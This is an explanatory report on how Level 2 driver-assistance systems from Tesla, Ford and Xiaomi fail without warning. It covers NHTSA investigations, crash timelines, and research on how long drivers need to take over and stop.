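In some of the red-light cases, FSD seemed to stop completely and then drive into the intersection while the light was still red. Brown described the same sequence at the railway gate. This kind of error is hard to supervise because the car has apparently just recognized the signal, so the driver has little reason to expect it to move.

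By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Electrek counts these as 80 documented violations, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes them only as reports that may relate to the alleged defect. NHTSA also asked Tesla for the mileage driven with FSD on, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

In its December request, NHTSA also now listed violations and attempted violations at railway crossings as part of the alleged defect, and told Tesla to identify every incident at a crossing. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing the driver's steering, braking and acceleration, any alerts, and what the system had detected. These records could settle disputes like the one over Brown's car.

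NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. This matters more than whether the driver was legally responsible, because telling drivers to pay attention doesn't solve the problem if FSD pulls into oncoming traffic too abruptly for even an attentive person to stop it. NHTSA had said at the outset that some lane changes seemed to give drivers little notice or opportunity to act.

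Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026, but Electrek reports two extensions, the second to 9 March. Tesla said it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day, or roughly 28 days of work. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave the company until 13 April to answer two requests, one about its tests and analyses of the problem and the other about changes it had made to the system.

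A preliminary evaluation like PE25012 is the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall, as Carrier Management (2025) explains. By October 2026, there was no public sign that the agency had closed PE25012 or moved it to the next stage. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation that month without reporting either step. PE25012 can be confused with PE24031, another FSD investigation, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026. PE24031 concerns poor visibility, and Electrek lists the traffic-violation case, PE25012, separately.

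### What is a safe record at one crossing worth?

Several of the red-light incidents in PE25012 happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable there. It understood that Tesla had since acted to address it. The same pattern of problems recurring at one place appears at Frigoli's crossing, the boat ramp, and the small bridge in the Australian trial, where FSD weaved almost every time.

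Errors that cluster like this make average failure rates misleading for an individual driver. Suppose FSD gets 1% of closed crossings wrong. It might have a 1% chance of failing at every crossing, or it might fail nearly every time at one crossing in a hundred and never at the others. In the second case, most owners could accurately report a perfect record, while a few using the same software had to brake every week to avoid a potentially fatal crash.

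Years of safe trips over one crossing usually don't show a driver which group they are in, because the car didn't have to stop on most of those trips. A commuter who crosses a railway twice a day, 250 days a year, and finds the crossing closed one time in fifty makes 500 crossings a year, but the car has to stop for a train on only ten of them. A car that fails at one closed gate in ten would still have about a 35% chance of stopping correctly all ten times, and even a car that fails at one in four would have about a 6% chance.

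The conditions also have to be similar for those ten stops to help predict the next one. If they all happened in daylight, they may reveal little about how the car will behave on a winter evening, as the boat ramp suggests. Stopping for a gate that is already down is different from stopping for one that starts to fall as the car arrives. A software update can make the car better or worse at stopping, so a record from last year's software only partly applies. Brown said he had driven more than 40,000 miles with Tesla's driver assistance before it first failed.

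A driver learns much more from a single failure than from a single success. If the car has once failed to respond to a particular signal, the driver should expect it to fail again under similar conditions and take over beforehand, at least until there is good evidence that Tesla has fixed the fault. Frigoli was ready for the failure on his second drive, but someone driving the same road for the first time would not have been.

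At railway crossings, a driver can avoid depending on any of this by braking as soon as the lights flash, whatever the car seems about to do. The driver loses very little by doing so, because the car has to stop anyway. Braking early wouldn't have helped Brown, whose car had already stopped. He would have had to keep his foot on the brake for the whole wait, which would also have switched the system off.

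## Why does the car often fail without warning?

A car can alert its driver only to problems that its software detects. If the lane markings disappear, the software can detect this and sound a chime. If it misses a stopped car, however, it responds as it would on an empty road, so the car continues at its set speed and no alert sounds. SAE International's standard accepts this as a normal limit of Level 2. In the passage the NTSB quotes, the standard warns that for a Level 2 system there are "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to".

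Software can also fail without warning after it detects an object. It may not brake because it rates the object as too unlikely to be a real obstacle, or it may detect everything correctly and plan the wrong path. The Tesla on the Belgian cycle street had presumably detected the cyclist, because it was trying to drive around the bike. In NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations, some Teslas seemed to stop for a red light and then drove through it. The software had detected no problem with its own plan, so nothing triggered an alert. All these failures can look the same to the driver, who sees only that the car hasn't slowed down.

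### What a Ford recorded before it crashed

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Ford was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The impact pushed the Elantra into a Toyota Prius, and the drivers of both those cars died. Neither the Ford nor its driver, who was impaired by alcohol, reacted before the crash.

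BlueCruise stored data for the last two seconds, and the NTSB used them to reconstruct what the sensors had picked up:

- **2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact:** The system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It had not detected the Elantra, which was 64 metres away at the two-second mark.
- **0.4 seconds before impact:** The system detected a stationary vehicle for the first time, about 15 metres ahead. The camera had not registered a threat, so the signal probably came from the radar alone. The system had little confidence that the object was a hazard and did not request emergency braking.
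- **Last 0.2 seconds:** The system requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether it sounded, and it would have come too late anyway.

The late detection did more harm than the low confidence. Very hard braking takes about 22 mph off a car's speed each second. If the Ford had braked that hard from the moment it detected the Elantra, it would have slowed by less than 9 mph and still hit the Elantra at more than 60. If it had started braking that hard when it was two seconds away, it could just about have stopped in time. The Genesis was already in the next lane by then, so it was probably no longer blocking the view.

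Eight days earlier, another Mach-E in hands-free mode had hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered. That Mach-E recorded less data, so there is no comparable timeline.

### Why not brake for everything?

Even if the Fords had detected the stationary vehicles in time, their adaptive cruise control would not have slowed them down, because Ford designed it not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car mistakes a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle and brakes suddenly in front of other traffic.

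Part of the difficulty is how radar works. Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching, which makes a moving car easy to pick out. But a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar, so the system has to tell them apart by their position. At long range, a small error in the angle can make an overhead sign appear to be in the middle of the lane.

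Higher speeds make this worse, because the car has to start braking further from the obstacle. At a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, but about 187 metres from 75 mph. At that distance the sensors are less reliable, and Ford said the chance of selecting the wrong target is higher.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why designers worry so much about false alarms. Suppose a car on the highway passes 100,000 harmless stationary objects for every vehicle that is stopped in its lane. If the software brakes for 95% of the stopped vehicles but also for one harmless object in 10,000, it will brake wrongly about ten times for each time it brakes correctly. Drivers would switch it off. Now suppose the designers require much more certainty before the software brakes, so that it brakes for only one harmless object in a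 million. False alarms fall by 99%, but the software might now brake for only half of the stopped vehicles. Any system with imperfect sensors faces this tradeoff, though better sensors make it less severe.

False alarms do happen. Truckers have complained that guardrails on a curve or the shadow of an overpass had set off emergency braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-magazine article. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking in certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a travel lane, which made them the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit.

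Ford's 65 mph limit is therefore defensible by itself, but much harder to defend in combination with hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control was designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle. Emergency braking was a weak backup because it acts only on high confidence from radar and camera together. The driver was effectively the only protection against hitting a stationary vehicle at high speed, at night and with other cars manoeuvring nearby. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking systems to reach the necessary confidence in those conditions.

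### What Ford's manual left out

A careful owner could not have learned about the 65 mph limit from the manual. Ford's general warning about cruise control left it out, and the manual implied that emergency braking would help by saying that it detected both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. The manual also said that performance could suffer in certain conditions and that the system had trouble with vehicles "at night without tail lights". The taillight warning didn't fit either crash well, because the Honda in San Antonio probably had its taillights on and its hazard lights flashing, and the Elantra seems to have had at least some rear lights on.

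Experience could mislead an owner too. The cruise control classifies a vehicle as stationary only if its sensors have never detected it moving. The Ford can therefore slow down behind traffic that brakes to a halt, even from above 65 mph. Below that speed, it can also respond to vehicles that were already stopped. After months of seeing both, an owner could reasonably conclude that the car stops for stopped cars.

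The gap didn't show up in safety tests either. The 2022 Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests by three safety organisations, but the US tests with a stopped vehicle ran at no more than 25 mph, and the European ones at no more than 50 mph.

NHTSA's stricter 2024 standard requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and in the dark, and to at least apply the brakes at up to about 90 mph. Braking too late to prevent a crash can still greatly reduce the risk of injury. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet away. It cites research that found the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact to be roughly 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

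NHTSA has proposed moving large manufacturers' compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The proposal also includes procedures to check that emergency braking detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. Such alerts would help when a sensor breaks, but the Philadelphia crash could have happened with every part working.

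### Glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility should be an easier case for an alert, because the software only has to detect that the view is bad and warn the driver in time, not find the car hidden in the fog. Tesla built a degradation detection system to do this when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 to examine whether that system works.

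The investigation started with four crashes. In one, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash, or the need to report it, prompted the update, although NHTSA doesn't say so.

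On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It had identified nine crashes by then, and Just Auto reports that it was checking whether six others were related. The number of cars under investigation rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

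These two failures probably tend to occur together because the software uses the same cameras to detect what is on the road and to judge how much it is missing. Glare that hides a car also removes some of the detail the software could use to make that judgment. Fog and dust can thicken gradually, with no sharp change to trigger an alert. The driver will often notice the glare or fog too, but can't tell whether it is bad enough to make the cameras unreliable, and as long as the car drives smoothly, the system seems to be working.

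Tesla estimated that its own update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean an earlier alert rather than a prevented crash. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think that the update would have helped in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

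The count of nine crashes in a fleet of 3.2 million cars may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also excludes drives on which FSD lost sight of the road and the driver took over in time.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

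On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

In several requests, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. At 70 mph, if the system takes two seconds to recognise a dust cloud and another second to sound an alert, the car travels 94 metres before the driver hears anything.

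In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla instructs, is more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a chime. Tesla may have had the reasonable aim of sparing drivers a frequent and usually unnecessary alarm. NHTSA asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene.

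NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the software miss more real cases. It requested counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for each update. These counts would show how Tesla had balanced false alarms against misses.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title is only weak evidence of what engineers concluded. Radar works through fog and glare, so it could have provided a second source of information in some of these crashes, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the cars brake. The Ford in Philadelphia probably had only a radar signal, without support from the camera, and its software didn't act on it.

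In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a different solution, direct photon counting, as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes. NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have it. Even if the method works as Tesla describes, it may help less in fog and dust, which can block light from a distant object before it reaches the camera.

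NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and videos and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believed these claims would have little reason to take over in fog.

CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla's formal position is still that drivers must be "fully attentive". That makes drivers responsible for watching the road, but it leaves open whether the car gives them enough warning when its cameras fail.

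Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and it does not appear to have made them public. In November it began releasing FSD version 15 to selected owners. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's own claims that the new version handles speed better in bad weather and improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Slowing down more naturally in rain is a different skill from detecting when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

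NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In early December 2026, there was no public sign that EA26002 had led to a recall or that the agency had closed the case.

### Autopilot's last second

Sometimes the automation stops controlling the car before a crash, but too late for the driver to respond. In 2022 NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings activated in most of the crashes, also immediately before impact, and emergency braking intervened in about half. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one, according to Fortune (2022).

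The driver was formally in control when the car hit. But at 60 mph, as at Doty's railway crossing, a car covers 27 metres in a second, and a driver needs about 72 metres to react and stop. In the last moments of the trip, the automation may have stopped steering before the driver started.

A handover works only if the driver has time to notice the alert, understand the danger and act. In many of these crashes, there would have been enough time. According to Fortune, NHTSA judged that in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicle about eight seconds before impact on average. Even an alert halfway through that time would have left four seconds to respond. But if the software doesn't detect a parked fire engine until the last second, it can't alert the driver any earlier.

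Late detection is the simplest explanation for the late disengagements, although the average doesn't show what happened in each crash. Some critics suspect that Tesla makes Autopilot switch off so that the company can say it wasn't on at the moment of impact. That would make little difference to the federal crash data, because the Standing General Order requires a manufacturer to report a sufficiently serious crash if the Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. For the visibility crashes in EA26002, NHTSA uses a 15-second window.

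The 2022 investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas in 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The recall was meant to make drivers pay more attention, not to improve how well the software detects parked vehicles.

Teslas have continued to hit emergency vehicles, though it isn't always clear whether the software was driving. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The car's logs could show whether it was,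 and whether the software detected the patrol car before the impact.

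## How much time does a driver have to step in?

Even a driver who is watching the road needs time to stop. At 75 mph on a dry road, the driver has to start reacting to a stationary car while it is still about four seconds away. At 25 mph, a little over two seconds is enough. Both figures assume a quick reaction and hard braking. Many drivers probably need longer, especially when the car gives no alert.

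### The time needed to stop

While the driver reacts, the car keeps going at full speed and covers a distance equal to its speed times the reaction time. Once the driver brakes, the car needs a further distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Dividing the total distance by the speed gives the time-to-collision at which the driver has to start reacting:

time needed = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

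Suppose the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to stop can be measured in seconds of travel at the car's initial speed. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), it is 2.3 seconds, including 0.8 for braking. At 75 mph (33.5 metres per second), it is 3.9 seconds, including 2.4 for braking.

Rain increases the braking term because it reduces the tyres' grip. For wet roads, the table uses an assumed maximum deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, though the real maximum varies with the tyres and the depth of the water.

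| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.3 s (26 m) | 2.9 s (32 m) |
| 50 mph | 3.1 s (69 m) | 4.3 s (96 m) |
| 75 mph | 3.9 s (131 m) | 5.7 s (191 m) |

A driver who responds slightly too late can still hit the object at high speed. At 75 mph on a dry road, a driver who has three seconds instead of the 3.9 needed to stop hits it at about 46 mph. With two seconds, the driver hits it at about 67 mph, because they spend most of that time reacting.

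Drivers often have more time than they need. In the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA had on video, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for about eight seconds on average. That is twice the time needed to stop from 75 mph, so many of those drivers probably had enough time but weren't paying attention.

### Steering and moving objects

At high speed, steering around an object can take less time than stopping. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. With the same 1.5-second reaction time, the driver needs 2.4 seconds to steer around the object, compared with 3.9 seconds to brake from 75 mph. Below about 28 mph, braking takes less time.

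The driver of the Hyundai Genesis in Philadelphia seems to have avoided the stopped cars by swerving. But a swerve helps only if there is free space beside the obstacle, which the driver may not have time to check. In this example the car is also moving sideways at about 10 mph by the end of the swerve, so the driver has to straighten it without losing control. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so a driver who does both at once gets less of each.

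When the object ahead is moving in the same direction, closing speed replaces the car's own speed in the formula. A car doing 75 mph behind one doing a steady 50 mph needs 2.3 seconds, the same as a car approaching a wall at 25 mph. It needs more time if the car in front is braking. An oncoming car keeps approaching even after the driver has stopped, so braking alone may not prevent a crash. Pedestrians may walk clear before the car arrives, so slowing down can be enough. But one may also step out when the car is less than two seconds away, when even an alert driver often can't stop.

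### How quickly do drivers take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time between a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 75 mph, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds has to start reacting when a stationary car is at least 5.1 seconds away to avoid hitting it.

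Much of the variation reflects how urgent the situation was. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in the most urgent situations, typically those with at most eight seconds until a collision, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. They took about 1.3 seconds longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. Drivers were about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment.

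In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. They put 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph and asked them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

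Nothing on the road required these drivers to hurry, and people with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their position before taking over, so the slowest times don't mean that a driver needs 25 seconds to avoid a crash. But an alert that gives the average driver enough time can still leave slower drivers with too little. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton said that designers should accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

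### What changes when there is no request?

In a silent failure, the driver has to work out from the car's behaviour alone that something is wrong and what to do about it. When the system should brake but doesn't, the lack of braking is often the first clue.

The stopping-time formula shows how little time a driver has left after waiting for that clue. Suppose the system usually brakes for a stationary object at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. From 75 mph, it would start braking when the object is about 5.6 seconds away. If it doesn't, the driver has 1.7 seconds to start reacting before the 3.9-second mark.

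At 25 mph, the system would start braking only 1.9 seconds from the object, too late for a driver who needs 2.3 seconds. A driver who starts reacting then would hit the object at about 18 mph. Under these assumptions, a driver who waits until the system has missed its normal braking point can't stop in time at any speed below about 35 mph.

Takeover studies offer little direct evidence on silent failures, because only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions without a takeover request. When researchers compared conditions with and without a request in the same study, the request made drivers about 0.58 seconds faster. Across studies, drivers took slightly less time without a request (2.40 seconds on average) than with one (2.75 seconds), but the studies without requests differed in other ways, such as more often involving Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the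 road already.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate these influences. For an urgent takeover at Level 2, with no visual distraction, handheld device or other traffic to consider, its coefficients imply a reaction time of about 1.5 seconds with an audible request and 1.8 seconds without an audible or vibrating one. Having to consider other traffic raises the second estimate to 2.2 seconds. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is therefore reasonable for an attentive driver who hears an alert, but probably too short for many silent failures.

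Even 2.2 seconds may be too low for a real silent failure. The average leaves out participants who never reacted and so would have crashed. Many participants had also practised taking over during the experiment, whereas a real driver may have gone months without needing to. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may feel less pressure to react quickly because they can't get hurt. An attentive driver may also spot a hazard early and brake before the system makes a mistake.

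### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Drivers with very little time to take over tend to react quickly, sometimes by braking or steering too hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short takeover time can therefore indicate danger rather than skill. They cite an earlier review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time took longer but handled the takeover better.

A driver who takes an extra half-second to check the next lane may avoid swerving into another car, but if a stationary car is two seconds away, that half-second uses a quarter of the available time. A fast response can also be wrong, as it perhaps was when Joshua Brown pressed the accelerator at the railway gate in Plano.

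Researchers can't judge whether a takeover was safe from reaction time alone. They also need to know how hard the driver braked or steered and how close the car came to the hazard.

### What happened in thousands of real takeovers

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined takeovers on real roads. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, covering 99 vehicle models from 23 makes, including Toyota, Volkswagen, Honda, Hyundai, Ford and Tesla. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the driver-assistance system disengages to ten seconds after. It combines video of the road with records of the car's movement, the driver's actions and the system's status.

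The clips came from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to an ordinary car. In about two-thirds of the clips, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. In the rest, openpilot was driving.

Most of the takeovers were for routine manoeuvres. Drivers were turning in 4,192 clips, changing lanes in 2,581, and stopping for a traffic light or sign in 3,090. Wang and Zhou excluded these, along with some unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car.

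In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median interval was 0.08 seconds. This is mostly because pressing the brake often switches the system off. The interval doesn't include the time the driver took to notice a problem, which may have been several seconds. Because the interval is so short, the time of disengagement is a poor guide to whether the driver or the system acted first.

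The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This doesn't necessarily mean the drivers braked badly. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is three seconds. If the car in front holds its speed, the driver can avoid a crash by braking at just under 1.7 metres per second squared. But time-to-collision starts to rise immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 3.3 metres per second squared. With gentler braking, the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. If the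 driver brakes at a steady 2.5 metres per second squared, time-to-collision falls slightly before it rises, and the cars never get closer than 10 metres.

The 78.5% is also less alarming than it sounds because even a brief dip counts. If time-to-collision falls steadily over the five seconds before disengagement, its lowest value comes at the end, so any further fall sets a new low. The data also can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts resolved within five seconds, meaning the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or time-to-collision returned to its earlier level for at least a second. The estimate is uncertain because the sensors lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 of the 2,031 cases.

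Some takeovers came much closer to a collision. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases they had selected for signs of danger, such as a low time-to-collision or hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 40% of these 323 cases, and braking exceeded 5 metres per second squared in 17%.

In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but was missing from the recorded tracking data, appeared there late or didn't match it. These cases, from a dataset with many makes of car, look like possible silent failures. But the recordings don't include the carmakers' internal data on which vehicle their systems were following, so a factory system may have detected a car that the recorded data missed.

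### How drivers judge when to brake

As a car approaches another vehicle, that vehicle's image grows in the driver's view, slowly at first and then much faster. This effect is called looming. Wang and Zhou measure it as closing speed divided by the gap, the inverse of time-to-collision. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, looming is 0.2 per second when the gap is 40 metres and 0.4 per second when it is 20 metres.

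They then used looming to model how drivers braked in 822 takeovers where the car kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

deceleration = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Here speed is in metres per second and gap is in metres. The model also includes a delay of about a third of a second, which partly reflects the car's own response and so isn't a human reaction time. The model implies that drivers brake harder when looming increases and, at the same level of looming, when they are going faster or the gap is smaller.

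For example, at 25 metres per second (56 mph) with a 40-metre gap and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the model gives a deceleration of about 3.1 metres per second squared. With a 20-metre gap and the same speeds, it gives about 7.2. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the minimum deceleration needed to avoid a collision is 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Drivers in the study generally braked harder than the minimum, which leaves a margin in case the vehicle ahead slows down.

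The model worked reasonably well for drivers whose data hadn't been used to fit it. When it was given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, its median error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. This suggests that looming is a good way to summarise drivers' braking. It doesn't prove that drivers rely on looming, because a standard car-following model did about as well.

Wang and Zhou also asked whether drivers take over when the system lets the car approach traffic more aggressively than a person would. They used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the car's actual position and speed. For each 0.01 per second by which looming in the assisted car exceeded looming in the simulation, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher.

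That result supports the idea that drivers notice a failure to brake by comparing the car's behavior with what they would do themselves. But the extra looming improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. When the researchers set their full model to raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparison episodes, it flagged 48% of takeovers, and it flagged only 29% of takeovers at least a second in advance. Drivers were clearly also responding to other things, perhaps including brake lights several cars ahead.

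The people in the dataset are not a random sample of drivers. Many contributed recordings voluntarily, and someone who installs openpilot probably knows more about driver assistance than an ordinary owner. Such drivers may notice mistakes sooner, or trust the system for longer because they enjoy testing it. The five drivers who contributed the most also accounted for 75 of the 308 takeovers in the main looming analysis, although the result held without them.

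The video shows only the road ahead, so unlike the glance record the NTSB obtained for the San Antonio crash, it can't show when drivers first saw a hazard. The braking results are for cars following other vehicles and may not apply to pedestrians, railway gates or barriers. Because the dataset consists of takeovers, it can't show how often drivers should have intervened but didn't.

### The Xiaomi crash, second by second

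On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Roadworks had closed their side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. According to CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025), the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with Xiaomi's Level 2 highway system switched on.

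Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The details below come from Carscoops and Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025).

| Time | What Xiaomi's data show |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and presses the brake to 38% |
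| Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The driver in the Xiaomi SU7 crash had roughly two to four seconds between the alert and the impact. News reports give different figures because Xiaomi didn't publish an exact time for the impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the interval at no more than three seconds. Southern Metropolis Daily's (南方都市报) *小米SU7事故后* (2025) says the car recognised the obstacle about two seconds before the collision.

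Because of those two seconds of uncertainty, the published data can't establish whether harder braking would have prevented the crash. If the impact came two seconds after the alert, the barrier was only about 60 metres away when the alert sounded. A driver who reacted after one second and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would still have hit it at about 92 km/h, only slightly below the actual impact speed of 97 km/h. If the impact came after four seconds, the barrier was nearly 120 metres away, and the same driver could have stopped with about ten metres to spare.

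The SU7's driver seems to have reacted quickly, taking control about one second after the warning. Since the published times are in whole seconds, the real interval could have been anywhere from almost zero to nearly two seconds. TechNode cites an NHTSA figure of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an imminent alert. A driver who took that long would have travelled 74 metres before responding and, if the barrier was 60 metres away, would have hit it without braking.

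All of this depends on Xiaomi's account. The company gave its data to the police, and authorities in Tongling set up an investigation team, as Shen reported at the time. No official finding on the crash appears to be public. Accident reports in China generally aren't, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, so outsiders can't check Xiaomi's timeline against an independent reconstruction.

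In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety* (2025) attributes the recall to the risk that the highway driver-assistance system would fail to recognise or respond adequately to extreme scenarios.

An earlier alert, 200 metres from the barrier, would have made the driver's task much easier. At 116 km/h, the car would have taken more than six seconds to cover that distance. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped in time by braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, about half as hard as in an emergency stop.

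## Why did some drivers not step in, and who was held responsible?

The driver of the Xiaomi SU7 took over within about a second of the car's alert. In the two fatal Ford crashes of 2024, neither driver braked or steered. The driver in San Antonio had a clear view of the stopped car for about three times as long as he needed to stop, but he was mostly looking at a screen. The driver in Philadelphia had less time, had been drinking and was probably holding a phone.

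After crashes like these, investigators, prosecutors and juries have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the driver and how much to the company that built the system. Their conclusions have been quite different, partly because they were not all considering the same question.

### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear view

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend. He had bought his Mustang Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions to a charging station, with the car in hands-free mode in the centre lane of Interstate 10, travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane.

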